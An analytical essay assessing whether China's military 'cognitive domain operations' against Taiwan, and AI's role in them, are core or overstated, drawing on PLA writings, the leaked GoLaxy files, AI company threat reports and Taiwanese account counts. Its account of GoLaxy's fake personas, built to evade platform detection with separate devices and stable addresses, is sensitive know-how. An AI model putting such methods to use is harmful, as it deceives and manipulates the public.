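# AI and the Chinese military's "cognitive domain operations": judging whether the capability is core or overstated

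## What the Chinese military means by cognitive domain operations

Cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) are the Chinese military's concept for using information and other pressure to shape how an adversary's public, troops and leaders perceive events and make decisions. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, applies the concept to peacetime as well as to war. Its theorists have written about operations in the cognitive domain since about 2005. Outsiders look for examples of these operations mainly in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory.

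How much these operations matter is disputed. Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, says China waged "comprehensive cognitive warfare" on the island in 2025 through party, state and military bodies and through technology and marketing companies (Fang, 2026, *China Employs Government-Civilian Partnership in Cognitive Warfare Targeting Taiwan*). Taiwan's 2025 National Defense Report sets out plans to harden the population against such pressure before any invasion (Irregular Warfare Initiative, *Resistance is Victory*). Many US analysts share the concern and say AI is making the operations more central. But investigators at social media companies and some academic researchers find that most of the Chinese campaigns they can see reach few real people.

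Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of the word "core". Cognitive domain operations can be core to Chinese planning, meaning that the PLA writes them into doctrine, assigns units to them and funds them. They can also be core in the sense that they work, changing what people in Taiwan believe or what its leaders decide. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, since armies have often spent heavily on things that failed. Judging the first requires evidence from Chinese texts, organisations and spending, and most of the public evidence is in the texts.

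### From the "three warfares" to "mind superiority"

The PLA had methods for influencing opponents long before it adopted the concept of a cognitive domain. Since the early 2000s its approach has centred on the "three warfares" (三战), which China Brief's *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain* lists as psychological, public opinion and legal warfare. Psychological warfare targets the enemy's morale and judgement. Public opinion warfare uses the media to win over audiences at home and abroad. Legal warfare uses statutes and legal argument to justify China's actions and constrain its opponents.

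The newer vocabulary is largely American. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019), in *Cognitive Domain Operations*, traces it to a 2001 US Department of Defense report to Congress on network-centric warfare, which placed a cognitive domain beside the physical and information domains. US doctrine of 2006 described psychological operations to influence an adversary and military deception to mislead one. Many of the early Chinese writings appear to draw on a single 2005 book about American operations theory. The borrowing was not always careful. In one PLA article, the writers wrongly credit the US Army's 2016 operations manual with a focus on winning the advantage in the cognitive domain, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga suspects that they relied on other PLA authors.

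Beauchamp-Mustafaga, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, divides the Chinese research into three phases. The first focused on how commanders think and decide in wartime, and PLA writers did not treat the internet as the main way to reach them. Between 2013 and 2016 the research was defensive. The Iranian protests of 2009 and the Arab Spring had persuaded the Party that the United States could use social media to bring down governments, and PLA writers feared the same could happen in China. From 2016, articles in military journals began to treat enemy populations in peacetime as targets, and by the end of the decade researchers at several PLA institutions were using the term "cognitive domain operations". But in 2019 Beauchamp-Mustafaga still found the terminology inconsistent and judged that the PLA was very likely at an early stage.

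PLA authors give the idea an older origin. In *The evolution and development trends of cognitive domain operations*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) of the Air Force Early Warning Academy trace it from the classical stratagem of attacking the enemy's heart, through mass-media propaganda, to campaigns that rely heavily on social platforms' algorithms.

Zeng Huafeng, a leading theorist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, supplied the goal. In 2014 the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute, published a book by Zeng and Shi Haiming on "mind superiority" (制脑权), the power to shape or even control how an enemy thinks and decides. Zeng told the military newspaper *PLA Daily* that year that there were four tactics for winning it:

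- manipulating perception through propaganda narratives
- cutting off historical memory, so that people become open to new values
- changing how elites think, and through that their ideology
- taking apart the symbols on which a national identity rests.

In PLA usage, 制脑权 extends a series of conditions for victory that already included superiority at sea, in the air and in information. The term can also be translated as "brain control", which sounds like a device to English readers. Beauchamp-Mustafaga points out that PLA writers also use the same characters for the direct control of machines by human brains. A quotation about "brain control" therefore cannot support a claim about weapons without its Chinese context.

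### What the concept covers

A review of the security literature in Small Wars Journal observed that Western theorists mostly concentrate on the manipulation of civilians through social media. The Chinese definitions are wider. *认知域正成为未来智能化混合战争主战场* ("The cognitive domain is becoming the main battlefield of future intelligentised hybrid war"), which Li Minghai (李明海) wrote about three weeks into Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, combines military, political, economic, media, psychological and legal means in its definition. Any of these counts if it serves a national security aim by changing how a target thinks, and therefore how it decides and acts. Li's examples include an act that does not require social media, Vladimir Putin's announcement that Russia's strategic deterrent forces were going on special alert.

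The intended results are just as broad. Chu and Zhu (储, 朱; 2024), in *俄乌冲突中的认知域对抗* ("Cognitive domain confrontation in the Russia–Ukraine conflict"), list social disorder, mistaken decisions, broken troop morale and the overthrow of a government. Naganuma (長沼), in *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴* ("Characteristics of the cognitive domain operations envisaged by the PLA"), finds a similar range in *PLA Daily* and related writings, with an emphasis on military victory. The aim is to make the enemy submit without a fight, or to beat it after very little fighting.

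Some of the methods target headquarters. Beauchamp-Mustafaga cites a 2013 teaching guide from the Academy of Military Sciences that recommends planting false information in an enemy's information system so that commanders issue the wrong orders. A Chinese article from December 2011 had already proposed imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders for the same purpose. A 2018 framework from the National University of Defense Technology includes technology for measuring an opponent's psychological state, strengthening the thinking of one's own side, and disrupting the enemy's thinking with light or microwaves. It also covers preparing, implanting and detecting subliminal messages.

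The most visible part of the concept around Taiwan is the military drill. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes two large exercises in 2024, Joint Sword-2024A in May and Joint Sword-2024B in October. While ships and aircraft practised a blockade, official accounts and accounts posing as Taiwanese citizens exaggerated the PLA's abilities and claimed that the United States and Japan would not help. Drones dropped leaflets on Kinmen, a Taiwanese island close to the Chinese coast, warning people not to resist. The China Coast Guard published a picture of a red heart drawn around Taiwan on the day its ships encircled the island. Under information pressure, the report also lists a 2024 expansion of coast guard law that lets crews detain people in waters China claims.

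A definition this wide makes it harder to judge whether the capability is core or overstated. If a blockade drill, a nuclear alert and a coast guard regulation all count, cognitive domain operations are central to Chinese policy almost by definition. But none of the three requires AI, so that claim has little to do with AI. A finding that fake accounts reach nobody would also not apply to most of what the definition covers. Anyone who calls the capability core or overstated should first say which part of it they mean.

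### How much a Chinese text can prove

Essays in *PLA Daily* are the most plentiful evidence but also the weakest, because officers and academics use them to float ideas and editors use them to draw the ranks' attention to a subject. The phrase "social media warfare," for example, dates to a 2015 *PLA Daily* article and has appeared in the paper since, but China Brief states firmly that it is not PLA doctrine and predicts that it will stay mostly theoretical. The same analysis, by contrast, treats cognitive domain operations as the working concept behind actual interference in Taiwan.

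Many of the essays are also about other countries' operations. PLA writers study the US invasion of Iraq, Israel's 2014 war in Gaza and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Chu and Zhu study the war in Ukraine, where they see a Western cognitive campaign against Russia. An account of foreign methods is not a Chinese plan, though it comes closer to one when the writer ends with a recommendation, as Chu and Zhu do in urging China to improve its capacity for cognitive attack as well as defence. But a recommendation usually means that the capability does not yet exist in the form the writer wants. For example, one 2023 article on the Israeli example called on the PLA to "further establish a professional social media informatization unit".

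Teaching texts are stronger evidence, because they show what the PLA wants its officers to know. The best known is *Science of Military Strategy*, which the PLA's National Defense University revises from time to time. The 2015 edition was the first to mention social media, in a warning about foreign-sponsored "color revolutions". China Brief names future editions as the indicator to watch.

Official doctrine would be better evidence still, but outsiders see little of it. The US Department of Defense describes a joint operations outline, issued in trial form in November 2020, as the top of a hierarchy of doctrinal texts, with dozens more on the way. The strategic guidelines above it are secret. Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which PLA writers have called their "core operational concept" since 2021, sits between the guidelines and the outline. It means using networks, big data and AI to find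 weak points in the US military system, then using combined forces against them. So if "core" means the PLA's own ranking of its concepts, cognitive domain operations rank below Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, though they could still be important. Naganuma adds that China's 2019 defence white paper didn't mention cognitive domain operations, although it did cover "intelligentised" warfare, the PLA's term for war with AI built in throughout. Articles on cognitive operations multiplied only after that paper.

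The strongest evidence is that the PLA has committed people and money to the task. Beauchamp-Mustafaga reports PLA patents on cognitive domain technology dating back to at least 2018. The PLA has also worked on language. In 2017 a graduate student at a PLA political college explained how to adjust mainland Mandarin so that posts on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board, would sound local. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith (2024), in *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions*, find that translation has become a crucial part of PLA-directed research, partly to support influence operations, with ambitions beyond Taiwan and the United States. Naganuma still counts language among the PLA's weaknesses and expects defenders to face a much harder problem if generative AI removes that weakness.

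### Base 311

The most important unit here is Base 311, also known as Unit 61716, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga calls the PLA's leading psychological warfare unit. In 2019 it belonged to the Strategic Support Force, the branch that then combined the PLA's space, cyber, electronic and psychological missions. Its existence shows that the PLA has had a standing organisation for this work, which an essay alone could not establish.

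The base's achievements are less certain. In October 2018, a month before Taiwan's local elections, its engineers published an article on the equipment that cognitive domain operations would need. They named Facebook, Twitter and the messaging app LINE, and admitted that the PLA had done "little research on the technology and equipment" for working on such platforms. They asked for better big data, language processing and deep learning technology, and suggested buying or renting equipment from civilian firms. The admission is useful evidence, but engineers seeking funding have a reason to emphasize gaps. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the base was likely responsible for disinformation in those elections. The public evidence of military involvement comes largely from anonymous Taiwanese security officials, who blamed the Strategic Support Force. Other researchers have suggested that party departments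 or private contractors could have played a role.

In 2024 Beijing dissolved the Strategic Support Force and divided its work among an Information Support Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Aerospace Force. The Department of Defense says the Cyberspace Force is in charge of cyber operations and information warfare, so Base 311 probably belongs to it now, though the base's place in the new structure remains unclear. The department also judges that the PLA's cyber and other non-kinetic forces "probably are still contending with organizational challenges" after the change. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, sees both disruption and progress across the whole Chinese military.

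The PLA does not run every Chinese influence operation. The Department of Defense links Spamouflage, the largest known network of pro-Beijing fake accounts, to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Spamouflage's successes and failures are therefore weak evidence about the PLA's own units.

### What US officials have concluded

In its December 2025 report to Congress, the latest edition of its annual China military power report, the Department of Defense wrote that Beijing "almost certainly considers cognitive domain operations to be a key component" of the pressure it puts on Taiwan. The aim is to weaken the will to resist and deepen social divisions. "Almost certainly" expresses high confidence about what Beijing believes, and the sentence does not assess whether the operations work. The department lists them as one of four kinds of pressure, alongside diplomatic, military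 and economic, and its account mostly describes events of 2024.

That supports "core" in the first sense, at least for pressure short of war, but less so for war itself. The department lists a coercion campaign to push Taipei into negotiations among China's options, and considers the outcome highly dependent on Taiwan's will to resist and on outside support. It adds that such a campaign would be less decisive than an invasion, for which the PLA is also preparing. In its March 2026 threat assessment, the US intelligence community judged that leaders in Beijing "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan" in 2027 (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). This fits a policy of continued pressure, but doesn't show how much of that pressure is cognitive.

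Other official descriptions have a different target. The Pentagon's previous edition, from December 2024, listed the goals as influencing US commanders' decisions, demoralising troops and dividing American society (The Washington Times, 2024). In January 2025 Brendan Mulvaney, who directs the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, wrote that the PLA was already "attempting" to shape the "cognitive battlefield" before any shots were fired (The Washington Times, 2025). The public evidence supports his claim that the PLA is attempting this, but doesn't establish that it is succeeding.

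### Mind control or military routine?

*Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, by Gershaneck, gives the most alarmed reading. It says that the Party is already fighting a world war, "largely fought inside the heads of its targeted adversaries", and that the Party's immediate objective is to annex Taiwan. It also includes advances in "NeuroStrike", meaning lethal and non-lethal weapons that act on the brain, and gives AI a central role in achieving cognitive dominance. It opens by quoting *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, which predicted in June 2020 that "the battle for brain control" would soon be the key to cognitive warfare.

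The quotation is good evidence of ambition, since *Qiushi* is an authoritative place to publish, but it is a forecast. If "brain control" there translates 制脑权, as seems likely, it may mean only superiority over an opponent's thinking. The same caution applies to He Fuchu of the Academy of Military Sciences. *Cognitive Warfare* (Cheatham, Geyer and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as predicting that the human brain "will become a new combat space". Chinese writing does discuss weapons that disturb the brain, as the 2018 framework shows. But the signs of use that Beauchamp-Mustafaga collected in 2019 were thin: a US accusation that China had pointed lasers at pilots near its base in Djibouti, and unexplained illnesses at the US consulate in Guangzhou for which nobody had formally blamed any country. The texts support Gershaneck on how seriously Chinese theorists take the mind as a target, but they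 do not establish that China has a working means of controlling it.

Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, considers talk of mind control a distraction from the central issue, which is whether AI has been "meaningfully institutionalized within Chinese doctrine and operational planning", so that it speeds up China's decisions and disrupts its adversaries'. AI appeared throughout the theory essays Takagi examined in *PLA Daily* from 2023 and 2024, but mostly in practical roles such as situational awareness, decision support and unmanned weapons. When the essays discussed cognitive domain operations, they focused mainly on mass persuasion. Takagi judges that the boldest ideas, intimidating elites and directly manipulating senior decision-makers, remain "largely theoretical".

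The essays answer only part of this question. They are a fair guide to what PLA theorists discuss in public, but not to secret plans, and a method for manipulating Taiwan's president is unlikely to appear in a newspaper. The Department of Defense found that in 2024 the PLA was still developing the theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentised warfare while experimenting with AI-enabled capabilities, which supports Takagi's conclusion. Some PLA units may well have useful tools even at that stage. Evidence of whether they have them for cognitive operations would have to come from procurement records, patents, leaked company files and the campaigns themselves.

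## Are the AI systems planned, built or in use?

The evidence about AI in Chinese influence operations ranges from military journal articles to fake accounts on Taiwanese social media, and commentators often cite all of it in support of a single capability. Sorting it into four grades makes that claim easier to check:

- proposed in a paper: a researcher describes a system, or argues that China should build one
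- offered for sale: a company tells a customer or funder that it has a system and what the system does
- used for some tasks: an outsider has found AI output, or a record of AI use, in a real campaign where people still do much of the work
- run at scale: outsiders have observed AI doing most of the work across many accounts for a sustained period.

Each function is best graded separately, because one company may have monitoring software in daily use and a bot network that exists mainly in presentation slides. Even a system that runs at scale may not reach an audience.

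### Li Bicheng's design for social bots

A social bot is a social media account that poses as a person while software runs all or part of it. *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying* (Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, RAND, 2024) follows Li Bicheng (李弼程), a researcher who has spent years on the idea. Li worked at PLA research institutions before a mid-career move in 2016. According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony to a US congressional commission, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), Li is now a professor at Huaqiao University and no longer claims a PLA affiliation, but still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA funding.

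By 2016 Li was designing a system to create and distribute false content. In June 2019 Li and a co-author from Base 311, the psychological warfare unit, wrote that the PLA's posts were mechanical and ignored the personality, occupation and age of the supposed writer, which made them easy to identify and delete. Li proposed an end-to-end system in which AI would write and deliver the posts. It would draw on openly available data and tailor text to specific users, and people would keep a role in the process. In October 2020 Li and three co-authors added a model to simulate this "guidance" of public opinion.

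This is still a proposal, although the Base 311 co-author makes it a more serious one, because a likely user helped to write it.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission in February 2024 that there was "no direct evidence" that the PLA had adopted generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or sound, for influence operations. Beauchamp-Mustafaga instead pointed to signs that the PLA was ready to do so. It could download free models or get around the location limits on American ones, and even the original ChatGPT would have met its basic needs. Chinese developers were working on an estimated 130 large language models, the type of software behind ChatGPT, by September 2023. Li's research suggested that at least some people in the PLA had a plan for using them.

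Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote that the evidence might be missing because public sources are limited, because the PLA was slow to adopt the technology, or because it had decided the technology was not worth pursuing. Researchers in the Strategic Support Force, who would probably have supported the work, had published little about it, which was one sign that the PLA had not adopted the technology.

The case for readiness is stronger today than in April 2023, when researchers at an institute that supplies command systems to the PLA reported that Chinese companies were two to three years behind ChatGPT and that the military industry was further behind. Chinese models are now good enough for operators in other countries to choose them. But the PLA could have the means and the interest without having built anything, and RAND's wording remained cautious through 2024. *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation*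 (2024), a RAND newsletter item on the Li study, described China's results as "limited so far" and said Li "may be" the Chinese military's leading expert on generative AI. A month later, *Generative AI's Potential Role in Information Warfare* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Marcellino and Narayanan, 2024) still discussed how the PLA "may adopt" the technology against Taiwan.

Other Chinese military writers have asked for much the same thing. A 2022 article in the journal *Military Correspondent* urged using social bots for "information bombing" of enemy networks. The April 2023 paper predicted that bots with their own personalities and political leanings could hold long conversations and be harder to detect than paid human commenters. In June 2023, a group of authors proposed "precision cognitive attacks", in which a model would analyze a person's preferences and produce messages to match.

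Not all Chinese writers were enthusiastic about generative AI. Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, warned against both underestimating and overestimating it, and another article criticized it for inventing information and missing puns and historical allusions. Chinese experts also noticed that ChatGPT answered "China" when they asked where COVID-19 came from, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks fear of such politically risky answers could discourage officials from using the technology.

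### GoLaxy's pitch and GoLaxy's products

GoLaxy (中科天玑) is a Beijing data company that grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, in April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to PDFs in Mandarin that turned out to be the company's internal files. Goldstein pasted pieces of them into a language model to find out what they were, then showed them to Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist who was at first "very skeptical". The New York Times reported the find in August, and Vanderbilt now hosts the files as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*.

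The Record does not explain who put the files online. But a forgery is less likely because parts of GoLaxy's website, including a section on its government relationships, began to disappear when the Times asked the company for comment.

The central product is a "smart propaganda" system called GoPro. According to a presentation GoLaxy staff gave to leaders of the academy, the system collects political, military and economic material from eight million sources covering Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States, India and other places, and groups it into the day's main political events. It then looks for the people behind each event. In the presentation's example, it monitored 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong and picked out about 3,000 active participants and 100 opinion leaders. Its writing tools extend a passage, compose long texts or turn one draft into several with the same meaning. A control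 panel posts, comments and reposts through fake accounts on several platforms, and an evaluation step feeds the results back to the operators.

Another set of slides describes the fake personas, each with a nationality, language, time zone, set of interests and political leaning. The software chooses each persona's online behaviour to match. New accounts follow a different routine from old ones. To avoid detection, the company gives each persona its own device and a stable internet address.

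The files also contain profiles of real people. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found 170 detailed files on Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island. One project would sort people in the news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 in each group. Another would create at least 100 personas speaking Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English. The Record reports that the American material includes dossiers on 2,000 public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress. Doublethink Lab instead describes a template covering every member of the 117th Congress.

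Much of this describes what the company wanted to do or sell. In the GoPro presentation, the speaker did claim real use at the Ministry of State Security, the Joint Staff's intelligence bureau, front-line Strategic Support Force units and the State Council's office for Hong Kong and Macao. The speaker also reported several hundred humanlike bots on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. But the speaker called the work only the first step of a long march, said it had no dedicated state funding, and asked for more resources. The team wanted money, as the Base 311 engineers did in 2018, so neither its claims of use nor its account of the work's limits is reliable without outside evidence.

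The files also span several years. The presentation treats Hong Kong's national security law as recent news, which dates it to about 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Other files are from late 2023 and 2024. A March 2024 specification for an intelligence-monitoring platform leaves whole functions undefined, with a note that its authors would talk to the user while building. The 399 pages therefore describe several products, not one finished system, and the company may never have completed some of them.

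One slide sets out a plan for a Legislative Council election in Hong Kong. Staff would build up a batch of accounts and reply to anti-China users with reasonable-sounding comments, written by people with help from algorithms, to split the opposition. For Taiwan, GoLaxy completed a weekly report on the presidential campaign, dated 1 December 2023. It counted 634,448 posts and interactions that week and tracked how each party was doing. The analysts recommended mobilising a "net army" to rebut the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which accused the opposition Kuomintang of selling out Taiwan. The report shows that GoLaxy was monitoring Taiwanese opinion for someone, but not that anyone deployed the fake accounts it recommended.

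There is little public evidence that GoLaxy ran its own fake accounts. Doublethink Lab confidently attributes four accounts to the company, partly because GoLaxy engineers named in the files had followed or befriended two of them. Those four accounts are enough to support "used for some tasks", but not to show that GoLaxy ran several hundred.

Interpretations of the GoLaxy files differ. Goldstein and Benson wrote in the Times that AI-driven propaganda is "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated" (quoted in the AI Incident Database). Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) more cautiously describes the campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan as "apparently deployed". Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), which also draws on procurement records and company websites, concludes that fully autonomous systems are still mostly in testing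 and that GoLaxy has struggled to create personas on Facebook. Ohlberg's reading fits the files better, because GoLaxy's staff complained about the difficulty and cost of building up accounts.

Ohlberg also places GoLaxy in a large industry that monitors public opinion for Chinese officials. Many of the industry's "smart" commenting systems are tools for managing human commenters. One company's system mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance.

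GoLaxy says it is not affiliated with any government agency, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025), and Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation of direct government control. But Ohlberg reports that GoLaxy's chairman is also deputy director of the state institute the company came from, and GoLaxy has publicly listed military and security clients. The leaked client list includes Unit 61716, which is Base 311. This is the closest connection between the AI systems and the PLA's own influence unit. It suggests that the base was a customer but doesn't show whether it bought bots, monitoring reports or something else.

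### What the AI companies can see

Companies that run AI models can look for propagandists among their users. They often have better evidence than outside researchers because they can read what users asked the model to do. Microsoft published an early report of a Chinese case in September 2023. It found that suspected Chinese accounts had been using AI-generated images since about March, and that real users engaged with these images more than with earlier material. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought this use of AI was probably small-scale experimentation.

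In February 2026 OpenAI described more extensive use. A ChatGPT user, apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement, had tried to draft status reports about covert influence operations. The operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on dozens of platforms, and one status report mentioned 300 operators in a single province. Staff ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own equipment to generate content and to monitor and profile targets. ChatGPT mostly handled paperwork. Much of the operations' scale came from human labour, and the police rather than the PLA apparently ran them.

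In its *June 2026 Threat Report*, OpenAI reported banning two more clusters of accounts that it judged likely to have originated in China. The users tried to influence the American debate about AI and technology policy, and the first cluster used ChatGPT to produce social media material. The case is good evidence that AI was used for some tasks, but Taiwan was not the target.

These reports are incomplete because OpenAI and its competitors can each monitor the use of their own services, but not models running on someone else's computers. Chinese developers publish many open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. The staff in the February case were already using them. A Chinese unit that wanted to avoid notice would have little reason to use an American chatbot, so the cases OpenAI catches may come from more careless operators. A year with few cases in its reports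 would not be evidence that Chinese use had fallen.

US officials have described activity that the companies may not be able to see. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that operators in Iran, China and Israel used Chinese open models to build agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. In some campaigns, the agents handled every stage with very little human involvement. This comes closer to "run at scale" than anything in the GoLaxy files, and it weakens any claim that such systems exist only on paper. But the officials were anonymous and considered the campaigns crude. Their account also groups the three countries together, so it does not establish how much of the automation was Chinese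 or whether the PLA was involved.

Social media platforms can see how accounts behave but often cannot tell whether AI wrote the posts. In March 2026 Meta reported removing a network from China that posed as Taiwanese, criticised Taiwan's ruling party and spent about $15,000 on advertisements. Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, concludes that people appear to have coordinated the network by hand. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino (2023), in *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation*, reached a similar conclusion about a much larger Chinese network that Meta removed in 2023. Some Chinese operators evidently still run such networks without much AI.

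### Traces in Taiwan

In February 2026 a content farm, a website that mass-produces cheap articles, published an article with part of an AI prompt mistakenly left in it, giving researchers direct evidence of AI use. The instruction was to rewrite the text in Traditional Chinese for a Taiwanese audience, in no more than 500 words and without changing the historical facts. The line disappeared within two minutes, but a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history.

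Jao considers this stronger evidence of an operation aimed at Taiwan than Traditional Chinese text alone, because other communities also use that script. It is also a clear example of AI being used for one task, rewriting. A single prompt is not enough to establish how many articles the site produced this way or who ordered them. Content farms also publish for advertising money, so targeting Taiwanese readers does not prove that a state was the customer.

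Before Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026, researchers from Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab ran a broader search for any active system like GoLaxy's. They used a Vanderbilt tool that compares word choice, tone and language patterns to distinguish human writers from automated accounts. They found conventional fake accounts, AI-driven ones and mixtures of the two during October and November, according to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026).

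Many of the accounts first posted about food, animals or celebrities and later added posts supporting unification. Some posted provocative AI-generated pictures on Instagram for months before turning to politics on Threads, Meta's text-based platform. Some attacked the DPP directly, while others posed as its supporters and interacted with pro-China accounts in ways that spread Beijing's messages. The researchers called accounts that combined AI images with human writing "cyberborgs". Some accounts posted during office hours, which suggests that paid staff ran them.

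This supports part of GoLaxy's sales pitch, since patient, believable personas with AI-made faces were in use, probably in some number. Taiwanese officials separately alleged that 2,150 AI videos had targeted the vote, according to The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections* (2026). But the mixed accounts and office hours look more like the semi-automated industry that Ohlberg describes than like Li's end-to-end system. It is less certain who ran the personas, because language analysis can suggest that a machine wrote a post but cannot identify who employs its operator. Barnes (2026), in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, a New York Times article in Portuguese translation, attributes them to groups believed to be aligned with the Chinese government.

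The researchers had read GoLaxy's plans and looked for the kind of messages it had been exploring, tailored to people with particular views, but did not find any. This is evidence against the claim that such targeting was already widespread in Taiwan. It does not rule out a small trial, because a message written for one person may arrive in a private chat, where researchers who study public posts would not see it.

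## Counting accounts and measuring their reach

Taiwan's government usually cites volume, the number of suspicious accounts and messages it has counted. Platforms usually respond with reach, the number of real users who saw or responded to the material. The two sides' figures often seem to conflict when they measure different things, because a campaign can produce millions of posts that almost nobody reads. A third question is attribution, or who ran the accounts.

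### What the National Security Bureau counts

The National Security Bureau (NSB) keeps running totals of suspicious accounts and of what it calls disputed messages (爭議訊息). The Taipei Times (2025) reported the totals for 2023 and 2024, and the Taipei Times (2026) reported those for 2025. A later Taipei Times article covers early 2026. The nine-month figure comes from a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026).

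| Period | Disputed messages | Suspicious accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.329 million | about 16,600 |
| 2024 | 2.159 million | 28,216 |
| 2025 | 2.314 million | 45,590 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 860,000 | about 13,000 |
| January to September 2026 | more than 2.5 million | – |

The message count rose by 62% in 2024, although the newspaper reported that it had doubled. In 2025 it rose by only 7% while the number of accounts grew by 62%, so the two do not grow at the same rate. In the first nine months of 2026, the message count was about 48% higher than the 1.69 million recorded a year earlier.

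The bureau linked this latest rise to the local elections of November 2026, but most of the increase appears to have come earlier, judging by its own figures. It had counted 510,000 messages by early April 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Subtracting successive totals gives roughly 590,000 per quarter for the middle of 2025, 620,000 for the last quarter and 860,000 for the first quarter of 2026. The next two quarters averaged about 820,000. The count jumped around the turn of the year and then stayed level as the election approached. These estimates use rounded figures and stop at the end of September, before the last two months of the campaign.

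A message can be disputed without being false. English-language reports translate the bureau's category as "controversial information", "disputed or false" information or simply "disinformation", and 9DASHLINE's *Countering cognitive warfare* explains it as false or misleading information. But one example in the bureau's April 2025 report was Chinese comments on the chipmaker TSMC's investments in the United States, about which many Taiwanese genuinely disagree. An opinion on those investments can serve Beijing without containing a factual error. In 2025 the bureau passed more than 3,200 items, about one in 700 of those it counted, to other government agencies so that they could respond. The rest may also have been false, but evidently did not call for an official reply.

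Less is known about how the bureau counts messages. A 2020 investigation by Taiwan's Control Yuan, the government watchdog, found that the bureau had set up a task force in April 2018 to collect and study disputed messages. News reports of the annual totals do not explain whether a repost counts as a new message, how staff decide that a message is Chinese, or whether they searched the same platforms in the same way each year. Any of these could change the total by a large factor. If reposts count, for example, one rumour shared by a thousand real Taiwanese users could add a thousand messages.

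A separate breakdown for 2024 by Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense sorts about 1.5 million mentions into five themes and gives each a "coordination ratio" between 19% and 31%. If that ratio is the share of traffic from accounts acting together, most of the traffic on every theme came from accounts that showed no sign of coordination, some of which would belong to ordinary people.

A rise in the NSB's count is still informative. A jump of nearly half in one year is hard to explain by chance, and it fits what we would expect from cheap text and video generation. It could also come from better detection, or from operators moving to platforms that are easier to search. According to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, the bureau told legislators in October 2026 that Facebook's share had risen to nearly 70% and Threads' share had doubled, but these figures, like the NSB's count, don't measure audience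 size.

The bureau's description of the companies involved is more useful than its totals, because outsiders can look up a named company. Focus Taiwan's *China uses fake news sites, accounts to spread misinformation against Taiwan* (2026) summarises the bureau's analysis of 2025. Three marketing companies, Haixunshe, Haimai and Huya, created fake news websites. A fourth, the Wubianjie Group, ran content farms through Facebook pages that attracted followers with sensational stories and later switched to politics. Other Chinese firms built databases of online commentators and wrote software to manage bots.

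Domino Theory, an online magazine, adds that the bureau said Magic Data and iFlytek had covertly collected recordings of Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and Hakka. The bureau presented the collection as a finding, but wrote only that it did "not rule out" the use of these recordings to clone Taiwanese voices. The general picture matches the commercial industry that Ohlberg found in procurement records, but it does not show how many of the 45,590 accounts any of these firms ran.

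### Who runs the accounts?

An investigator who calls an account "Chinese" may have established only that it acts together with other accounts. Showing that the operators are in China takes more evidence, showing that they work for the state takes still more, and identifying which part of the state takes the most. Many reports establish only that the accounts are coordinated but imply the other three claims as well.

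On the eve of the November 2026 elections, for example, SETN reported an unnamed IT specialist's analysis of nearly 300 Threads accounts. In one week they took part in about 200 sets of coordinated reposts, and more than a hundred accounts liked something in the same second. That rarely happens by accident, but a Taiwanese party, a marketing agency or a fan club could buy the same service, so the timing alone is not enough to identify the customer.

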